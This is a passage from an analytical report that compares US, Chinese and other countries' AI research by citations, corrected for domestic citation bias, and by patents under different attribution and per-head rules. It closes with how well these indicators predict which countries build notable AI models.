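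Stanford gives no unknown share for citations, so nobody can rescale the citation figures in the same way. Dividing each country's share of citations by its share of papers suggests that the average US paper receives about 1.5 times as many citations as the average Chinese one. This estimate is uncertain because the citation figures may include citations made in 2024 to older papers, which would give them the same mismatch of dates as Stanford's patent citations.

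### Joint papers and papers in Chinese

Stanford uses full counting, which gives each country full credit for a joint paper, while Hung divides the credit in proportion to each country's number of authors. Full counting helps countries whose researchers often have a minor role in international teams.

The choice of counting method matters most for highly cited work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that 24% of each country's highly cited AI publications in 2019 were collaborations between the United States and China. If each country had 100 such papers, the two countries would receive 200 credits for 176 papers under full counting. Stanford's shares of all AI papers add to 100% when papers of unknown origin are included, so they appear to be shares of credits. The share of papers with at least one Chinese author would be somewhat higher.

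Like Stanford's figures, most of these datasets leave out research published only in Chinese. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which uses CSET's data, requires an English title or abstract. This lowers China's paper count and probably also its citation share, because papers in Chinese mostly cite other Chinese work. Including those papers would also increase the proportion of China's citations that come from Chinese work.

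### How much of China's citation count comes from home

A large country should receive many citations from its own researchers simply because it has so many of them, but it is hard to work out how many would be normal. *Paper tiger?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2025) does this for 3.75 million articles published between 2000 and 2021 in 461 leading English-language journals. The journals cover 20 fields of science, engineering and medicine, and each was in the top tenth of its field on two standard measures of citation impact.

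The team then collected all 202 million citations to these articles from papers in the Web of Science database, including papers in lesser journals. They used fractional counting for both the cited and the citing paper. If half of a paper's addresses were in China and a quarter of the citing paper's addresses were in the United States, the citation added 1/2 × 1/4, or one-eighth, to US citations of Chinese work.

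Their benchmark for the normal share of home citations is the country's share of the world's papers:

home bias = share of a country's citations that come from home − its share of the world's papers

The table gives results for four countries. The paper shares follow from the other two figures, and the last column is the actual home share divided by the expected share.

| Country | Citations from home | Share of world papers | Home bias (percentage points) | Actual ÷ expected |
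|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.2% | 14.9% | 42.3 | 3.8 |
| United States | 37.1% | 21.2% | 15.9 | 1.8 |
| India | 26.8% | 3.6% | 23.2 | 7.4 |
| Iran | 24.8% | 1.6% | 23.2 | about 15 |

China had the largest citation home bias of any country in 18 of the 20 fields, including computer science. The exceptions were space science and pharmacology. Distance and language did not explain the result. China's home bias in trade was among the lowest in the study, so it does not favour domestic partners in everything.

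China is less unusual when the actual and expected figures are compared as a ratio. Indian and Iranian papers exceed their expected number of home citations by a much larger factor than Chinese papers do. A small country can have a very high ratio but not a very high difference, because its researchers can supply only so many citations. This helps explain why the measure still seems to depend on a country's size, as Noahpinion observes in *Is the West falling behind in science?*. The difference is still the right measure for correcting national totals, because it gives the fraction of a country's citations that is in excess.

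### Correcting the totals

Qiu and colleagues keep all of a country's foreign citations and reduce its home citations to the number expected under the benchmark. Let C be all the citations a country receives, h the share that comes from home and p the country's share of the world's papers. Foreign citations are then C × (1 − h), and expected home citations are C × p. Adding them gives:

adjusted citations = C × (1 − h) + C × p = C × (1 − (h − p))

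Since h − p is the home bias, this simplifies to:

adjusted citations = raw citations × (1 − home bias)

China received 16.9 million citations, second to the United States, with about 81 million. The correction reduces China's count to 16.9 million × (1 − 0.423), or about 9.8 million, and the United States' count to about 68 million. China drops to fourth place, behind the United Kingdom and Germany, which had 13.8 million and 12.2 million before their own smaller adjustments. The researchers separately report that China's citations per paper fall from 39.7 to 23.0 after the correction, which closely matches the formula's result of 39.7 × 0.577, or 22.9.

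China's fall in the ranking is more certain than its exact position of fourth. The 14.9% benchmark is an average over 22 years, and China's share of the world's papers rose from about 5% in 2000 to 26% in 2018. Most Chinese papers are recent, so most of their citations date from years when a large share of the researchers who could cite them were Chinese. With 26% as the benchmark, China's home bias would be about 31 points, close to the average of 30 points that Qiu's team found when they separated the data into 20 fields and four periods. That would leave China with about 11.7 million citations, and it might then rank ahead of Germany.

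In another respect, the correction is too lenient, because it calculates expected home citations as a share of China's total, which already includes the excess. A stricter method starts from foreign citations alone. Foreign researchers, who wrote 85.1% of the papers, cited Chinese work about 7.2 million times. If Chinese researchers had cited it at the same rate, they would have added only 1.3 million citations, for a total of 8.5 million.

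### A rough correction for AI

The study ends in 2021 and covers 20 broad fields, so its results may not apply to AI. But CSET found that highly cited Chinese AI publications received only 35% of their citations from outside China, and so 65% from within it. *The state of global AI research*, from CSET's data project ETO, puts China's share of AI articles from 2017 to 2022 at 25%. The difference implies a home bias of about 40 percentage points, close to the 42.3 for all fields. This estimate is rough because it compares citations to highly cited papers with China's share of all AI papers.

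If the general figures hold for AI, China's 20.6% share of citations in 2024 would shrink by 42.3% to 11.9%, and the US share of 12.6% would shrink by 15.9% to 10.6%. China's lead over the US would fall from 8 percentage points to just over 1. Europe, with 19.5% of citations before correction, would move into first place unless its home bias, counting citations between European countries as domestic, were close to 40%.

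This is only an illustration, but it shows that China's lead in AI citations depends little on researchers in other countries. The same correction would not change China's lead in the number of papers.

### Do foreign researchers overlook Chinese work?

A high share of China's citations may come from home because Chinese researchers cite one another too much or because foreign researchers cite Chinese work too little. In the second case, the correction would unfairly lower China's citation share.

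There is good evidence of such neglect in chemistry. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Who stands on the shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, studied papers by 751 leading chemists outside the United States, 156 of them in China. They matched 6,905 papers from China with 9,287 from other countries. Matched papers had appeared in the same journal in the same year, had similar numbers of authors, and had lead scientists at similar career stages. They had also received similar numbers of citations from outside the United States, after a correction for home bias.

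The researchers then used a text-matching program to find later US papers on closely related topics, which gave them 188,753 pairs of papers. On average, the US paper had a 3.2% chance of citing the earlier one. If the earlier paper came from China, the chance was 28% lower. Papers from the other five countries they tested had no significant disadvantage, and German and Swiss papers were cited slightly more often than expected.

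Prejudice against Chinese names is an unlikely cause, since the team found no similar gap for researchers with Chinese names who worked outside China. Distance and language did not explain the gap either. It was about half as large for scientists in China who had trained in the United States, which suggests personal contacts matter. The gap did not clearly shrink over time.

The study probably doesn't overstate the gap by much. It judges quality partly by citations from other countries, and if researchers there also overlook Chinese papers, the matched Chinese papers would be better than their counterparts. However, the study covers only elite scientists in one field, and its text-matching step leaves out most of the citations that US authors made, since only about 14% of the US papers that cited the matched articles counted as closely related.

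Neglect on this scale would explain only a small part of China's home bias. Suppose Chinese researchers cited without bias, and all foreign researchers cited Chinese work 28% less than it deserved. Out of every 100 citations that Chinese work deserved, 14.9 would still come from China, but the other 85.1 would fall to 61.3. The home share would be 14.9 ÷ 76.2, or 19.6%, which is a home bias of under 5 percentage points. To produce the actual home share of 57.2%, foreign researchers would have to cite Chinese work 87% less than it deserved, or about 74% less even with the higher benchmark of 26%. Most of the bias must therefore come from citing habits within China.

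Those habits may have several causes. Qiu and colleagues point to the power of senior scientists in Chinese academia, and to earlier research on nanotechnology that found unusually heavy citation within Chinese institutions and networks. A psychologist commenting on the Noahpinion article described a joint paper with a Chinese professor that cited a senior colleague at Tsinghua University several times, partly out of deference. The citations were relevant but unnecessary. The home-bias study also found that in countries with a strong home bias, home citations were less likely than foreign ones to come from papers on a related topic.

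### Longer reference lists and citation trading

Longer reference lists inflate citation counts but don't necessarily change citation shares. If authors everywhere start to cite 40 papers instead of 20, every country's citations double and its share stays the same. Shares change only if lists grow faster in some countries than in others and authors in those countries favour work from their own country.

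Suppose countries A and B each publish 100 papers with 20 references each, and 60% of each country's references go to domestic work and the rest to the other country's. Each country receives 2,000 citations, half of the total. If A's authors double their reference lists, A receives 3,200 citations and B receives 2,800, so A's share rises to 53% although nobody's opinion of the research has changed.

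Weighting citations by list length, as Science-Metrix does for patents, returns both countries' shares to 50%. The home-bias correction would be wrong here because it would count A's longer lists as extra favouritism and reduce A's share to 44%. To correct for both problems, an analyst should weight the citations by list length first.

A third problem is organised citation trading, in which authors or journals may agree to cite each other, or pay for citations, regardless of relevance. Noahpinion suggests that implicit or explicit citation rings could explain part of China's home bias. The lower relevance of home citations is consistent with citation rings, but equally consistent with deference to senior colleagues. Neither the blog nor Qiu's team estimates how common citation trading is.

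National averages are also a poor way to correct for citation rings. If a ring operates entirely within China, the home-bias correction takes citations away from every Chinese researcher, including those outside the ring. If the ring spans several countries, its citations look foreign and the correction misses them. Weighting by reference-list length would miss a ring whose members keep their lists short. A better approach is to look for groups of authors who cite each other far more than comparable authors in their field, check whether their papers are about related topics, and remove the citations that have no good explanation.

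### Shares of the most-cited papers

Analysts often count only the most-cited papers, hoping to separate important work from sheer volume. This removes the large number of papers that hardly anyone cites, but a country that publishes more will still tend to have more papers near the top:

share of top papers = share of all papers × (country's success rate ÷ world success rate)

In ETO's data for 2017 to 2022, US authors contributed to 18% of all AI articles and 36% of the most-cited 10%. Chinese authors contributed to 25% of all articles and 31% of the most-cited 10%. The success rate, meaning the share of a country's articles that reach the most-cited 10%, was therefore about 20% for the US and 12% for China. China's 31% share reflects its high output more than its success rate.

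Other data put China ahead. Nikkei and the publisher Elsevier used about 800 keywords to find AI papers, according to KrASIA's *China trounces US in AI research output and quality*. In 2012, the United States led with 629 papers in the top 10% by citations. Free Malaysia Today's *China trounces US in AI research output and quality* (2023) reported that by 2021 China had 7,401, 70% more than the United States. But China published about 43,000 AI papers that year, roughly twice the US number. About 17% of China's papers reached the top 10%, compared with 20% of US papers, so China's lead in top papers came entirely from publishing more.

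Dividing a country's top-cited papers by its total output corrects better for volume. *S&E publications in the top 1% most-cited journal articles* (2026), from NCSES, the US government's statistics centre for science, does this for all sciences and compares each paper with others from the same subfield and year. NCSES concludes that the United States still has an advantage in highly cited publications. By contrast, a study reported by Chemistry World found that 1.67% of Chinese papers from 2019 were in the world's top 1%, compared with 1.62% of US papers. The difference is small, and the result can depend on how researchers adjust for fields where papers are cited more.

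Measures of top papers don't remove home bias either, because a citation from a colleague counts as much towards the threshold as one from abroad. Suppose an AI paper needs 100 citations to reach the top group, and a Chinese paper has 100, of which 65 come from China. If China writes 25% of AI papers, the method of Qiu and colleagues would keep only 25 of those 65, leaving the paper with 60 citations. The correction would also lower the threshold, but not by as much as it lowers this paper's total, because other countries have less home bias.

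### The top 100

Stanford HAI's list of the 100 most-cited AI papers is much more selective, covering about 0.04% of the papers published in 2024. China had 33 papers on the list in 2021 and 41 in 2024, while the US fell from 64 to 46. The table also gives each country's share of the credits that Stanford awarded to the ten places on its chart.

| Year | Chinese papers | US papers | Credits to all ten places | China's share of credits | US share of credits |
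|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 33 | 64 | 144 | 23% | 44% |
| 2022 | 34 | 58 | 128 | 27% | 45% |
| 2023 | 34 | 50 | 119 | 29% | 42% |
| 2024 | 41 | 46 | 155 | 26% | 30% |

China gained seven papers in 2024, but its share of credits fell slightly because the top papers that year had authors from more countries, which raised the total number of credits. Part of China's rise may therefore reflect more international collaboration. The US decline is clearer, since the country lost papers even as the total number of credits grew. Some of that decline is due to companies publishing less of their AI research. Industry contributed 17 papers to the list in 2021 and six in 2024.

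The small number of papers adds to the uncertainty. If the 100 papers were a random sample, chance alone could easily produce China's rise from 33 to 41, but probably not the US fall from 64 to 46. Stanford also counts Hong Kong separately from China. Hong Kong had 15 papers in 2024, so the combined total would be between 41 and 56, depending on how many of those papers also had authors in mainland China. If more than five had no mainland authors, the combined total would exceed the US figure.

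### The Australian technology tracker

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, publishes a technology tracker that features in many policy debates. For each technology, ASPI searches for relevant papers from a five-year period, ranks each year's papers by citations and keeps the top 10%. It then divides the credit for each paper among its authors' countries and adds up each country's share.

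Ranking each year separately keeps older papers from having an advantage, and dividing the credit avoids the double counting in Stanford's top 100. But a country's share of the top 10% still depends on how much it publishes, and the method doesn't correct for home bias.

Computer Weekly reported the tracker's results for advanced data analytics from 2019 to 2023. The United States had 14.4% of highly cited publications, and China had more than twice that share. India had 5.4% and the United Kingdom 4%. All ten leading institutions were Chinese.

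China also published 8,672 papers on the subject, 2.5 times the US total of 3,454. A Chinese paper would be more likely than a US one to be highly cited only if China's share of highly cited papers exceeded 36%. The United Kingdom published only 719 papers, but each was about a third more likely than a US paper to be highly cited. Ranking countries by the proportion of their papers that are highly cited could therefore produce quite a different order from the tracker's ranking by share.

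### The 2019 forecast

Cady and Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, made an early forecast of when China would overtake the United States in *China May Overtake US in AI Research*. They analysed more than two million AI papers published up to 2018 from Microsoft's database of academic papers. They ranked each year's papers by citations, fitted straight lines to each country's share over the last five years of data, and calculated when the lines would cross.

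Their method of assigning countries was crude. They classed an institution as American if its web address ended in .com or .edu, and as Chinese if the address ended in .cn or .hk or its name included a word such as "China" or "Beijing". The .com rule classed Alibaba, a Chinese company, as American, but fewer than 2% of Chinese papers had any author at a .com address, so the effect on the result was small. Recent papers were a bigger risk, because those from 2018 had been out for a year or so at most and the database's citation counts were partly estimates.

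| Most-cited papers | Forecast year for China to overtake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 2019 | Probably correct |
| Top 10% | 2020 | Correct to within a few years |
| Top 1% | 2025 | Plausible, but too early to confirm |

The forecast for the top 50% was probably right. CSET found that China had caught up in the top 5% by 2019, and China has generally done better in broader groups than in narrower ones.

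The sources disagree about when China passed the United States in the top 10% of papers by citations. In 2018, the United States was ahead by only 29% to 26.5%. Asia Business Daily's *China's AI Research Surpasses the US in Both Quantity and Quality* reports that China took the lead in 2019 in the Nikkei and Elsevier data, a year earlier than forecast. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research* uses OpenAlex data and puts China ahead by 2022. ETO's data suggest that China passed the United States after 2020, because the United States leads by five percentage points in the totals for 2017 to 2022. If China had passed it in 2020, the totals should be about equal, or China should be slightly ahead because the later years have more papers.

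The forecast for the top 1% is harder to judge. The US lead in Stanford's top 100 shrank from 31 papers in 2021 to 24 in 2022, 16 in 2023 and five in 2024. If it kept shrinking at the same average pace, China would have moved ahead in 2025, the year Cady and Etzioni predicted. The top 1% is a much larger group, with over 2,500 papers a year, so China may well have passed the United States there already.

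Hung reports that China had about 48% of high-impact AI publications in 2025 and the United States about 13–14%. These figures are too unreliable to settle the question, because papers from 2025 had been out for only a few months when he analysed them. He also puts the average Chinese AI paper from that year at about 38 citations, which is implausibly high for such recent work. Cady and Etzioni planned to examine whether researchers favour authors of their own nationality, and whether this would speed up China's rise in the rankings. The home-bias results suggest that it did, so China may have reached each of these milestones earlier than it would have on foreign citations alone.

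## Crediting patents to countries and dividing by population

South Korea still leads in AI patents per head when analysts assign patents to countries in other ways. Luxembourg's second place is based on about 83 patents, most of which probably belong to Chinese applicants.

### The nationality of a patent

An analyst can credit a patent to the country whose office granted it, the country where its owner is based or the countries where its inventors live. The office shows where someone wanted legal protection, the owner's address shows where the invention is controlled, and the inventors' addresses show roughly where the research took place. According to de Rassenfosse and co-authors, such choices can greatly change patent counts.

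Suppose a US company's subsidiary in Zurich develops a speech recognition system. Two of the three inventors live in Switzerland and the third in Germany. The company files first at the EPO, then in the United States and China. All three offices grant a patent, and the US grant comes first.

| Rule | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|
| Office of first filing | EPO |
| Office of first grant | United States |
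| Every granting office | EPO, United States and China, one patent each |
| Owner's address, if the parent company owns the patent | United States |
| Owner's address, if the subsidiary owns it | Switzerland |
| Inventors' addresses, full counting | Switzerland and Germany, one patent each |
| Inventors' addresses, fractional counting | Switzerland 2/3, Germany 1/3 |

Switzerland gets no credit in four of the seven cases, although the work took place there. To measure how often owners and inventors live in different countries, the OECD's *Indicators of the Internationalisation of Science and Technology* (2009) divides the number of patents with a domestic inventor and a foreign owner by the number of all patents with a domestic inventor. If the result is 40%, a count by owner credits 40 of every 100 domestic inventions to other countries.

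Patent offices generally classify applications by the applicant's nationality or residence, as China IPR notes. Research by a foreign-owned company in China can therefore count as Chinese, while an invention made in China but assigned to a US parent counts as American. The Cayman Islands were the tenth-largest foreign source of Chinese invention patents in 2024, according to the National Law Review's *2024 Annual China Filing Statistics Released* (2025), probably because Chinese internet companies such as Alibaba incorporate overseas to accept foreign investment.

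The main AI rankings avoid this problem by ignoring owners. Stanford HAI uses the office of the earliest recorded grant, while Our World in Data's *Annual patent applications related to artificial intelligence* (2026) uses the office of first filing, as a proxy for where inventors expect to develop, make or sell their inventions. WIPO (2015) used the first applicant's country of residence. If that was missing, it tried the applicant's address and name, then related records and the first inventor's residence. As a last resort, it used the office of first filing for some historical records.

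### The ranking for 2024

The table compares Stanford HAI's AI patent rates with WIPO's rates for applications in all fields, which WIPO credits to the applicant's country. Multiplying a country's AI patent rate by its population gives the approximate number of patents.

| Country | AI patents per 100,000 people, 2024 | Approximate number of AI patents | Resident applications per million people, all fields, 2022 |
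|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 14.3 | 7,400 | 3,559 |
| Luxembourg | 12.3 | 83 | Not ranked |
| China | 7.0 | 98,000 | 1,037 |
| United States | 4.7 | 15,900 | 757 |
| Japan | 4.3 | 5,300 | 1,749 |
| Germany | 1.3 | 1,090 | 736 |
| France | 0.62 | 420 | 358 |
| United Kingdom | 0.60 | 420 | 252 |
| Switzerland | 0.21 | 19 | 1,168 |

The text of the AI Index misprints the first three rates as percentages, but the chart has the correct unit. If South Korea had AI patents equal to 14.3% of its population, it would have about 7.4 million, or 56 times the world total for 2024.

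The European rates are misleadingly low. Stanford HAI's comparison of patent portfolios lists the EPO separately from the countries, so a patent first granted there evidently doesn't count towards Germany, France or Switzerland. A Swiss company that patents through the EPO or in the United States adds nothing to Switzerland's total of 19.

WIPO's per-capita figures include residents' filings at the EPO, and they ranked Switzerland third in the world in 2022, ahead of China. South Korea's rate is 68 times Switzerland's in the AI ranking but only three times Switzerland's in WIPO's. Even if Swiss companies specialise less in AI than South Korean ones, that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

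Counting applications filed anywhere in the world changes the order again. Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026) gives totals by country of origin, again for all fields. South Korea has about 6,200 applications per million people, Japan 3,800, Germany 1,600, the United States 1,400 and China 1,350. Germany and the United States move ahead of China because their applicants file abroad more often, and each filing counts separately.

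### Luxembourg's 83 patents

Luxembourg has about 677,000 people, so each patent adds 0.15 to its rate per 100,000 people. It would have ranked first in the world in 2024 with 15 more AI patents, and behind China with about 36 fewer. It would take about 75,000 patents to change China's rate by as much as 36 change Luxembourg's. WIPO leaves countries with fewer than a million people out of its per-head ranking.

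Residents probably own few of the 83 patents. According to WIPO, Luxembourg's patent office received 3,833 applications in all fields in 2024, and residents filed 119 (3.1%) of them. For residents to own all 83 AI patents, about 70% of their applications in a typical year would have to result in AI patents. That is implausible, because metallurgy is the largest field for applicants based in Luxembourg, and computing isn't among their top five. The steelmaker ArcelorMittal is one of the country's leading international applicants.

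Most of the other applications appear to come from China. Chinese applicants filed 2,177 invention applications in Luxembourg in 2023, more than they filed in Canada or Singapore, according to the National Law Review. WIPO reports that total applications at the Luxembourg office grew 38.5% in 2024, which implies a 2023 total of about 2,770. Nearly four-fifths of those were Chinese.

WIPO's list of foreign applicants also points to a Chinese majority once EPO applications are removed. The list puts the United States first with 47,833 applications and China third with 23,213, but these figures include applications to the EPO, and the Luxembourg office received only 3,714 foreign applications that year. Subtracting China's 20,762 EPO applications from 2023 leaves about 2,450, or two-thirds of the Luxembourg office's foreign total, though this calculation mixes two years.

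Stanford HAI's rule could credit a Chinese invention to Luxembourg. Luxembourg checks only the formalities of an application and can grant a patent despite a negative finding on novelty, according to the filing agency Yezhimaip. A company that files in both countries could receive its Luxembourg patent while a Chinese examiner is still assessing the invention, and the whole patent family would then count for Luxembourg. If residents account for the same share of Luxembourg's AI patents as of its applications, 3.1%, excluding foreign patents would reduce the country's rate to 0.38, between those of Australia and Greece.

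These shares cover all fields, and Stanford HAI does not show who owns the AI patents, so Chinese ownership of those patents is an inference. China's subsidies for foreign patents and its target for "high-value" patents may have given applicants a motive to file in Luxembourg.

Tax and company registration probably explain very little of Luxembourg's AI patent rate. The country taxes income from patents lightly, and some foreign groups have subsidiaries there that apply for patents, such as Phinia Delphi Luxembourg, part of a US maker of fuel systems. But if such a subsidiary owns a patent first granted in the United States, Stanford credits it to the United States. WIPO credits applications to the applicant's country, so registration can affect its figures more. Yet applicants based in Luxembourg filed 431 resident applications in 2024, including those at the EPO, or about 640 per million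 people. That is about a sixth of South Korea's rate, whereas in the AI ranking Luxembourg's rate is 86% of South Korea's.

### Why South Korea patents so much

South Korea's first place reflects domestic activity much more than Luxembourg's second place does. Residents filed 79.5% of the applications at its patent office in 2024, according to WIPO. To see whether the country is unusually focused on AI or simply patents a lot, one can split the rate into two parts:

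AI patents per head = all patents per head × AI share of patents

| Granting office | All patents per 100,000 people, 2024 | AI share | AI patents per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 247 | 5.8% | 14.3 |
| Luxembourg | 457 | 2.7% | 12.3 |
| China | 74 | 9.4% | 7.0 |
| United States | 94 | 5.0% | 4.7 |

AI makes up a similar share of patents granted in South Korea and the United States, and a much smaller share than in China. South Korea leads in AI patents per person because it grants far more patents of every kind per person. The AI shares are somewhat too low because the AI counts include only inventions first granted at each office, while the totals include every grant. This probably affects the United States most, since foreign applicants receive about half of its patents.

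Large electronics companies are a major reason for South Korea's high rate. A new drug may depend on a few patents, but a smartphone can involve thousands, many of them for small improvements, according to China IPR. The five South Korean applicants with the most international applications from 2022 to 2024 were all Samsung or LG companies. An international application is a single filing that lets the applicant seek patents in many countries later.

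In 2025, Samsung Electronics ranked second in the world with 4,698 international patent applications, and LG Electronics ranked fourth with 2,400, according to WIPO (2026). In 2024, the two companies filed roughly 28% of South Korea's total. Universities file only about 8% of the country's international applications.

South Korea's AI workforce has a similar focus. In the data Stanford HAI uses, 20% of the country's AI authors and inventors specialise in hardware, chip design and connected devices, the highest share of any country covered. Patent applications to the national office are still growing and reached a record 260,797 in 2025, according to The Financial News' *Korea’s Patent Filings Top 260,000 for First Time* (2026).

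### Researchers per head

Counting contributors to AI instead of patents almost reverses the ranking. The data company Zeki identified 658,000 people outside China who had contributed to AI research, datasets or new models. In 2025, Switzerland had 110.5 of them per 100,000 inhabitants and Singapore had 109.5, according to Stanford HAI. The United States had 64.8, Germany 58.1, the United Kingdom 49.6 and France 27.5. South Korea had 5,960 in total, or about 11.5 per 100,000, and Japan had about 5 per 100,000.

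Switzerland ranks first for AI researchers and developers but last among the 15 countries on the patent chart. Its many specialists may publish papers or work for companies that patent through the EPO or abroad. Stanford says Switzerland and Singapore lead the world in AI researchers and developers, but the Zeki data behind that claim cover only 21 countries and leave out China and Luxembourg.

### What a per-head figure can answer

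Dividing by population shows how concentrated an activity is, but not whether a country has enough resources to train a leading model. A small country needs as much compute, money and staff to do that as a large one.

Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. If every country had the same capacity per head, Luxembourg would have about 1,400 of these chips and the United States about 710,000. A training run that needed 100,000 chips for three months would take Luxembourg more than 17 years using its entire stock, while the United States could in principle finish it in under two weeks using all of its own.

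The same applies to staff. Switzerland has 1.7 times as many AI authors and inventors per head as the United States, but the United States has 22 times as many in total. A small country can partly make up for its smaller total by hiring abroad, attracting foreign investment and renting chips in other countries, but its capability still depends on the total staff, money and chips it can gather.

Per-head figures are useful for other questions, such as how widely AI skills have spread. The United Kingdom has 3.4 times as many AI specialists as Switzerland but less than half as many per head. Patents per head are a poorer guide to the spread of skills than specialists per head, because a few companies can produce a large share of a country's patents. Small countries also need per-head figures to compare their policies with those of larger countries, although a high rate alone doesn't show that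 a policy caused it.

Dividing by GDP shows how much a country patents relative to the size of its economy. In WIPO's ranking for 2024, South Korea had 6,870 resident applications per $100 billion of GDP, China 4,977, Japan 4,149, Switzerland 1,506 and the United States 1,053. China's rate was 4.7 times that of the United States, whereas its rate per head was 1.4 times as high in 2022. The gap is wider by GDP largely because China produces less per person. Luxembourg falls to 14th, with 496. GDP is a better divisor for Luxembourg than population, because nearly half of its workers live in neighbouring countries. They contribute to its economy and its inventions but aren't counted in its population.

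For judging policy efficiency, the number of researchers seems a better denominator than population, because it compares output with the people who could have produced it. But the patent and researcher counts have to cover the same people. Dividing the 2024 AI patents by Zeki's 2025 headcounts gives about 1.2 patents per person in South Korea and 0.07 in the United States. South Korean researchers are unlikely to be 17 times as productive as American ones. Zeki looks for people with a visible record in AI and takes their career data from the open web, so it probably misses many of the engineers behind South Korea's patents.

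## How well the indicators predict who builds frontier models

If patents and citations measure capability, the countries that lead in them should also build the leading models. Across ten countries, those with more AI patents tend to have more notable models, but the link weakens a lot when the United States and China are excluded. Patents per head and highly cited papers are worse predictors than the number of patents.

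### Ten countries compared

The table lists three indicators alongside each country's notable models. Stanford HAI reports shares of all AI citations for only a few large places, so the table uses the number of papers each country has in HAI's top 100 as a proxy for citation share.

| Country | AI patents granted, 2024 | Per 100,000 people | Papers in the top 100, 2024 | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
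| United States | 15,920 | 4.7 | 46 | 50 |
| China | 97,990 | 7.0 | 41 | 30 |
| South Korea | about 7,400 | 14.3 | 4 or fewer | 5 |
| Japan | about 5,300 | 4.3 | 4 or fewer | Not listed |
| Germany | about 1,090 | 1.30 | 8 | 0 |
| France | about 420 | 0.62 | 4 or fewer | 1 |
| United Kingdom | about 420 | 0.60 | 9 | 1 |
| Luxembourg | about 83 | 12.3 | 4 or fewer | 0 |
| Singapore | about 79 | 1.31 | 6 | Not listed |
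| Switzerland | about 19 | 0.21 | 7 | 0 |

The model counts come from the February 2026 snapshot of Epoch AI's database, as charted by Stanford HAI for seven countries and territories. The April update raised the top three counts to 59, 35 and 8 without changing their order. A country missing from the chart may still have produced a model. Germany, Luxembourg and Switzerland almost certainly had none, because Stanford's total for Europe is two and France and the United Kingdom account for both. Japan and Singapore could each have had one, but probably not more, because the chart includes several places with a single model.

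A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. If a and b are the distances of a country's two ranks from the average rank, then:

rank correlation = Σ(a × b) ÷ √(Σa² × Σb²)

Countries with equal values share the average of their ranks. The main figures below assume that Japan and Singapore had no notable models, and the ranges show how those figures change if either or both had one.

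| Correlation with notable models | All ten countries | Without the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents | 0.74 (0.64 to 0.86) | 0.48 (0.28 to 0.73) |
| AI patents per head | 0.35 (0.35 to 0.45) | 0.10 (0.10 to 0.37) |
| Papers in the top 100 | 0.48 (0.36 to 0.48) | −0.14 (−0.35 to −0.11) |

Ten countries are too few to prove much. With a sample that small, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The correlation for total patents does so in most versions of the test, but its true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The sample also isn't random, because several countries were included for their unusual patent figures.

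Economic size accounts for much of the result. Ranking the same ten countries by GDP, which contains no information about AI, gives a correlation of 0.58 with their model counts. Large economies have more engineers, companies and money, so they tend to have more patents and more models.

Without the United States and China, the threshold rises to about 0.74, and none of the indicators reaches it. Removing South Korea as well cuts the correlation for total patents from 0.48 to 0.16. Four of South Korea's five models came from a single developer, LG AI Research, so one company's decision to build large models greatly affects the test.

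The order below the top two also changes quickly. *Number of notable AI models by select geographic areas, 2024* (Bett, 2025) lists France third, with three notable models. In 2025 France had one, and South Korea was third.

### Citations inside the model count

The test is partly circular because Epoch uses citations to choose notable models. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the page that sets out the database's rules, a model needs to meet only one of these conditions:

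- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 prices, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than a million monthly users
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark
- historical significance comparable to the conditions above
- selection by Epoch's staff as equally notable

Epoch AI's 2024 *Epoch Database Guide* set the citation threshold lower, at 1,000, and Epoch AI's main database page still gives that figure. If a country's researchers cite one another heavily, more of its models could meet the threshold and be listed, and the country would then appear to confirm that citations predict models.

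For 2025 the effect is probably small, because few papers reach 5,000 citations within a year. It matters more for totals that go back a decade or more. Citations also play an indirect role, because a benchmark can count as recognised by having at least 100 citations.

The list may also undercount China. Epoch AI used a broader dataset to study trends in Chinese training compute because Chinese models had historically been less likely to qualify as notable. Correcting for this would narrow the gap between the two countries but probably not change the rank correlations, since China would need 20 more models to match the United States.

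### Benchmark scores and training compute

Benchmark scores avoid the citation problem, but they allow a clear comparison of only two countries, the United States and China. The United States has led since 2023 in Epoch AI's capability scores, which run to the end of 2025. Total AI patents, patents per head and the share of paper citations all put China ahead. Only the share of patent citations and the number of papers in the top 100 put the United States ahead, the latter by just 46 to 41. With two countries, an indicator chosen at random would be right half the time.

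Counting models by training compute covers more countries. Epoch AI calls a model "large-scale" if its training used more than 10²³ operations, a fairly low threshold that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more to reach. In its data through September 2025, over half of these models came from the United States and a quarter from China. The European Union had 45 and the United Kingdom 42, although Germany alone had more than twice as many AI patents as the United Kingdom in 2024.

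In these figures, each model counts toward the country where its developer is headquartered, which can hide work done elsewhere. The British total is particularly sensitive to this choice because Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to a US company.

Nine of the ten countries in the test had built at least one large-scale model by the end of 2025. Luxembourg, which ranks second in the world in patents per head, is the exception in Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025). Our World in Data had added Bulgaria and Poland to its list by August 2026, but not Luxembourg.

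Total compute is even more concentrated than the number of models. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* attributes nearly all the estimated training compute for Epoch's notable models to the United States and China. The calculation leaves out models without a compute estimate, which matters because several leading developers no longer disclose the details needed to make one.

### The companies that patent and the companies that build

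National totals combine very different organisations, so comparing individual organisations is a better test. Stanford SCCEI names the leading holders of AI patents in Fang and colleagues' data, which end in 2023. Stanford HAI lists the 20 organisations with the most notable models in 2025.

| Organisation | Position in AI patents | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | First or second in almost every US subfield | Not listed |
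| Google | Among the US leaders | 12 |
| Tencent | Among the leaders in most Chinese subfields | Not listed |
| Baidu | Among the leaders in most Chinese subfields | 1 |
| State Grid | A leading holder in China, with 2,075 patents | Not listed |
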